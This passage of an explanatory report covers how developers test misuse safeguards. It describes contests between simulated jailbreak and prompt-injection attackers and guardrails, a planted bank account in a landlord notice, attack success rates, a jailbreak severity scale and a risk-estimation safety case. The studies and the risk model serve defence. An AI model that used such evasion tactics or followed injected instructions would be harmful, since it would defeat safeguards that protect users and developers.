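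#### Testing again after each change

Any of these results can go out of date when the developer retrains the classifier or releases a more capable model. The same can happen when attackers change, for example because someone publishes a new technique or a better open-weight model makes automated searching cheaper. The developer then has to run the test again.

The new test should also include old attacks, because retraining can reopen vulnerabilities that an earlier version had closed. A fixed collection of attacks is useful for this. Passing it proves little, but if a safeguard fails against attacks that anyone can look up, the developer knows at once that something is wrong.

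### Contests between simulated attackers and guardrails

Hiring people to repeat a test after every change is slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore simulate the contest by having an AI attacker and a guardrail (a safeguard that checks what a model or agent is about to do) take turns learning from each other. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this co-evolution. Each side's improvement changes which of the other side's methods still work.

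*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used such a contest to study what a guardrail should tell people when it blocks something. In one example, a user asks an agent to update a rent payment after a notice from the landlord, but an attacker has put a different bank account in the notice. A guardrail that refuses without explanation stops the theft, but the rent doesn't get updated either. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker can forge a second record. A safer message says that the request covers the rent amount, not the recipient, which lets the agent finish the job without telling the attacker what to fake.

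Their attacker read every refusal and tried again. The attacker and the guardrail each learned over four rounds by revising written lists of tactics, using 65 practice scenarios. Averaged over three AI agents, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 78.4 to 14.1 per cent with the finished guardrail, and the agents still completed more than 85 per cent of ordinary tasks when no attacker was present.

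Explaining refusals helped attackers when the guardrail had not been trained to do it. In a test with one agent, 30.3 per cent of attacks succeeded when the guardrail gave a fixed refusal, and 39.3 per cent succeeded when it explained its refusals under hand-written rules. After training in the simulated contest, the guardrail still explained its refusals, but only 31.1 per cent of attacks succeeded. With the trained guardrail, the agent also completed 9.8 percentage points more of its users' tasks under attack than it did with the fixed refusal.

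Man and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive tests. Without any guardrail, at most 0.2 per cent of the fixed attacks in a standard test succeeded against each of two leading agents, compared with 66 and 74 per cent of attacks in the adaptive test. The adaptive attacker could also rewrite the user's message before the agent saw it, so adaptation accounts for only part of the gap.

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a longer contest between a jailbreak attacker and a guardrail. The attacker began with 50 strategies and reached 200 by collecting ideas from public sources, combining them and learning from refusals, while the guardrail trained against it. With at most 60 queries per harmful request, the final attacker succeeded on 93.7 per cent of requests to GPT-5.5 and 78.2 per cent of those to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

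The researchers saved seven versions each of the attacker and the guardrail, and tested every attacker against every guardrail. Later versions of each side did better against early versions of the other, so the guardrail seems to have lost little of its earlier ability. One likely reason is that the attacker kept its old strategies, so the guardrail continued to train against them.

Qi and colleagues also kept some families of attack out of training. These attacks got past the early guardrail 54 per cent of the time and the final one 26 per cent of the time. A guardrail trained only against the original 50 strategies let 49 per cent through. Training against a changing opponent therefore improved the defence against unfamiliar attacks, though about a quarter still worked. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because the researchers wrote these attacks in advance and didn't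 adapt them to the guardrail.

#### Beating the newest attack and losing to an old one

Suppose a developer trains each new guardrail only against the latest attacker: guardrail 1 against attacker 1, guardrail 2 against attacker 2 and guardrail 3 against attacker 3. The table gives invented figures for the share of attacks that succeed.

| | Guardrail 1 | Guardrail 2 | Guardrail 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
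| Attacker 1 | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Attacker 3 | 75% | 65% | 10% |

Attackers can choose their method, so the highest success rate in a guardrail's column matters more than the latest one. Attacker 1's old methods, for example, succeed 60 per cent of the time against guardrail 3. A developer who tests each guardrail only against the attacker it was trained on will miss this, because those tests show a 10 per cent success rate every time and the safeguard seems to be keeping up.

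The developer could run guardrails 1 and 3 together. An attack would then have to pass both, so its success rate could be no higher than the lower of its rates against each guardrail alone. That limit is 10 per cent for attackers 1 and 3 and 30 per cent for attacker 2. But running both would raise false positives, and a fourth attacker could learn to beat the pair.

*FORK* contains a mild real example. Its third guardrail did worst against the second attacker, not against either of the two newer attackers. The margin was small, given that one scenario out of 65 changes the rate by 1.5 percentage points, and both sides had trained on these scenarios. The researchers chose the second guardrail for their main tests because it had the lowest average and worst-case rates. Later rounds of training had brought no overall improvement.

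To guard against this kind of forgetting, Man and colleagues kept every past attacker and trained the guardrails mostly against those that were hardest to beat. When they trained only against the newest attacker, 36.2 per cent of attacks in the adaptive test succeeded, up from 31.1 per cent. Dong and colleagues also recommend keeping a varied population of attacks, because different attacks expose different weaknesses.

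### Do simulated attackers behave like real ones?

A simulated attacker has one target and keeps trying until its budget runs out. Real attackers can give up or switch to an uncensored model. They also lose accounts and worry about the police, unlike the attackers in *FORK* or *DARWIN*. These contests can therefore show whether a guardrail has weaknesses, but they don't predict how much misuse will remain after the guardrail's release.

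Simulated attackers also put in a different amount of effort from real ones. Most of the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs just claimed to have permission, whereas *DARWIN*'s attacker can chain together three strategies out of 200. *DARWIN* may therefore overstate the threat from people like those hackers. It probably understates the threat from experts, because people in the 2025 competition found attacks that an automated search had missed.

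The attacker in *DARWIN* borrows from real ones, and much of its strength comes from methods that people had already made public. When the researchers stopped it from collecting new ideas from public sources, its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2 to 52 per cent. It would lack methods that criminals keep to themselves.

Defences that have learned to beat one simulated attacker can fail badly against another. Two earlier projects also trained defenders and attackers together, and released four defenders between them. When Qi and colleagues tested their own attacker on those four, it succeeded on 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests. The same could happen to *DARWIN*'s guardrail when somebody builds the next attacker. *FORK* takes a useful precaution by using one language model as the attacker in training and another in the main adaptive test.

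Researchers could check a simulation against history by starting it with, for example, the safeguards and jailbreaks of early 2023 and seeing whether it produces the methods that people on Reddit and Discord came up with later that year. But current language models' training data probably includes those jailbreaks, so the models might reproduce the methods from that data instead of finding them independently. A fair test has to use methods that real attackers develop after the model's training data ends, so researchers would have to make the prediction first and then wait.

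### How much does a jailbreak matter?

Success rates treat all jailbreaks alike, although some give an attacker nothing of value. The dispute over the Amazon researchers' technique for Fable 5 turned largely on this point. Shortly after the model's return, Anthropic published an early draft of its scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
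- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that takes specialists months to find scores zero.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, for instance when the developer can't fix the problem quickly, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

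Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same output from a jailbroken model today would provide no gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

A rating therefore needs a date and has to be redone as other tools improve. It can also go up, as when someone posts a confidential technique online and its discoverability score rises from zero to the maximum.

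If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, the baseline moves, and jailbreaks of everybody else's models become less severe on this scale because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The lower rating accurately measures what a single jailbreak adds, but if every developer relaxed its safeguards on that basis, attackers would find capable help everywhere. Developers also have an interest in low severity ratings for their own products, so it would help if an outside body did the scoring or at least checked it.

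### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A developer can't tell, even from a good cost curve, whether seven hours or seven weeks of protection is enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show one way to decide in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs covers a hypothetical developer facing attackers with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience.

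The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that cover the steps of a dangerous project. Red-teamers then try to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer completes over time. The red-teamers should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, and they should earn money for succeeding. They shouldn't own shares in the developer, because that would give them a reason to let the model pass.

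Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer doesn't enforce them on the testers. It tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time a replacement would have taken. If a new account takes half a day to arrange and a tester would have lost twelve, the developer adds six days. A separate team measures how long a replacement takes.

The next step is to turn that time into risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage when one succeeds, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people keep trying, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The expected damage per year is

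*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates *R* for a world with the protected model and for one without it. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

In this calculation, safeguards slow people down. If a person makes *Q* requests per day with an unguarded model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent on evasion.

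Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 40 attempts a year at a project that needs 100 answers from a model, and that anyone who gets all the answers has a 10 per cent chance of success. At five requests a day, the project takes 20 days with an unguarded model. If half of the attackers would spend that long, two attempts succeed each year. If evading safeguards adds 80 days and only 5 per cent of attackers would spend 100 days, 0.2 attempts succeed each year. If 0.1 would have succeeded without AI, the guarded model adds 0.1 successes a year, compared with 1.9 for the unguarded one.

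The result depends heavily on whether attackers can reuse a jailbreak. If someone finds a universal jailbreak in a day and it keeps working, the project takes 21 days and the risk returns almost to its original level. If instead each jailbreak takes four days to find and the developer blocks it after one day of use, the attacker needs about 20 jailbreaks, which takes the full 80 days. How quickly the developer blocks jailbreaks can therefore matter as much as how hard the first one is to find.

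The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that its classifiers detect, that appear online or that people report for a reward. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. The red team keeps working after release and may look for jailbreaks in the same places. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

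To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. That leaves two months to spare, but the margin depends on the example's settings. The researchers acknowledge that the argument wouldn't work for a harm that takes a few days or needs only a few answers. It also relies on the developer being able to cut off access, so it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

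The simulation leaves out an important kind of adaptation because it assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. News of a working jailbreak could attract more of them. In the formula, risk is proportional to *a*, so three times as many attempts would mean three times the risk. The comparison with a world without the model also has the same moving baseline as Anthropic's severity scale, so the risk a hosted model adds can fall while total risk grows.

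Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts would have to estimate how many people might attempt a rare and terrible crime and how long each would persist, with little data on either. The method still helps identify which assumptions matter. In the invented example, a developer would learn more by measuring how long a jailbreak survives than by timing the first break more precisely.

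### Forecasting the next adaptation

A developer could also test its understanding of attackers directly by writing down, before it releases a safeguard, what it expects them to do. A useful forecast specifies an event, a deadline, a probability and the evidence that will show whether the event happened. Anthropic's statement at the launch of Fable 5 that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks doesn't meet this standard, because it would hold whatever happened next.

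For example, a developer might give a 20 per cent chance that someone reports a universal jailbreak through its bounty programme within 30 days, and a 70 per cent chance that false claims of permission will be the most common trick among the accounts it bans. It might also give a 40 per cent chance that attackers double the number of accounts they use, and a 10 per cent chance that a paid service advertises access to the new model within a week.

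The developer can then score each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If only the second and third events happen, the scores are 0.04, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.01, for an average of 0.125. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. A tougher comparison is a forecast that attackers will carry on exactly as before. Judging by the history of spam, that forecast would often be right. Four predictions are too few to tell skill from luck, so developers would need to collect them over many releases or pool them with other companies.

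The evidence also has biases. Bounty hunters look for whatever the bounty pays for, and a developer's incident reports leave out the misuse it failed to detect. Reports from outside the developer would help, especially for predictions about people moving to another developer's model.

A good forecast may also prevent the event it predicts. If a developer expects attackers to split up their requests and builds a detector for that, the attackers may choose another method, and the forecast will look wrong because the developer acted on it. The developer can partly avoid this by making two forecasts, one for releasing the safeguard as it stands and one for adding the detector. It can score only the forecast for the option it chooses.

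Publishing the predictions in advance would give attackers a list of ideas. A developer could instead give them to an outside body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to open after the deadline. The developer then couldn't quietly drop the predictions that failed.

Clymer and colleagues come closest to this idea, because their safety case requires an estimate of risk a month ahead. But the safety case is for a hypothetical developer, the estimate covers total risk rather than what attackers will do next, and there is no step for scoring it afterwards. *FORK* and *DARWIN* measure how simulated attackers adapt but don't predict what real ones will do. AI companies may keep scored forecasts privately. Those could improve a company's own decisions but wouldn't help anyone else judge its safeguards.
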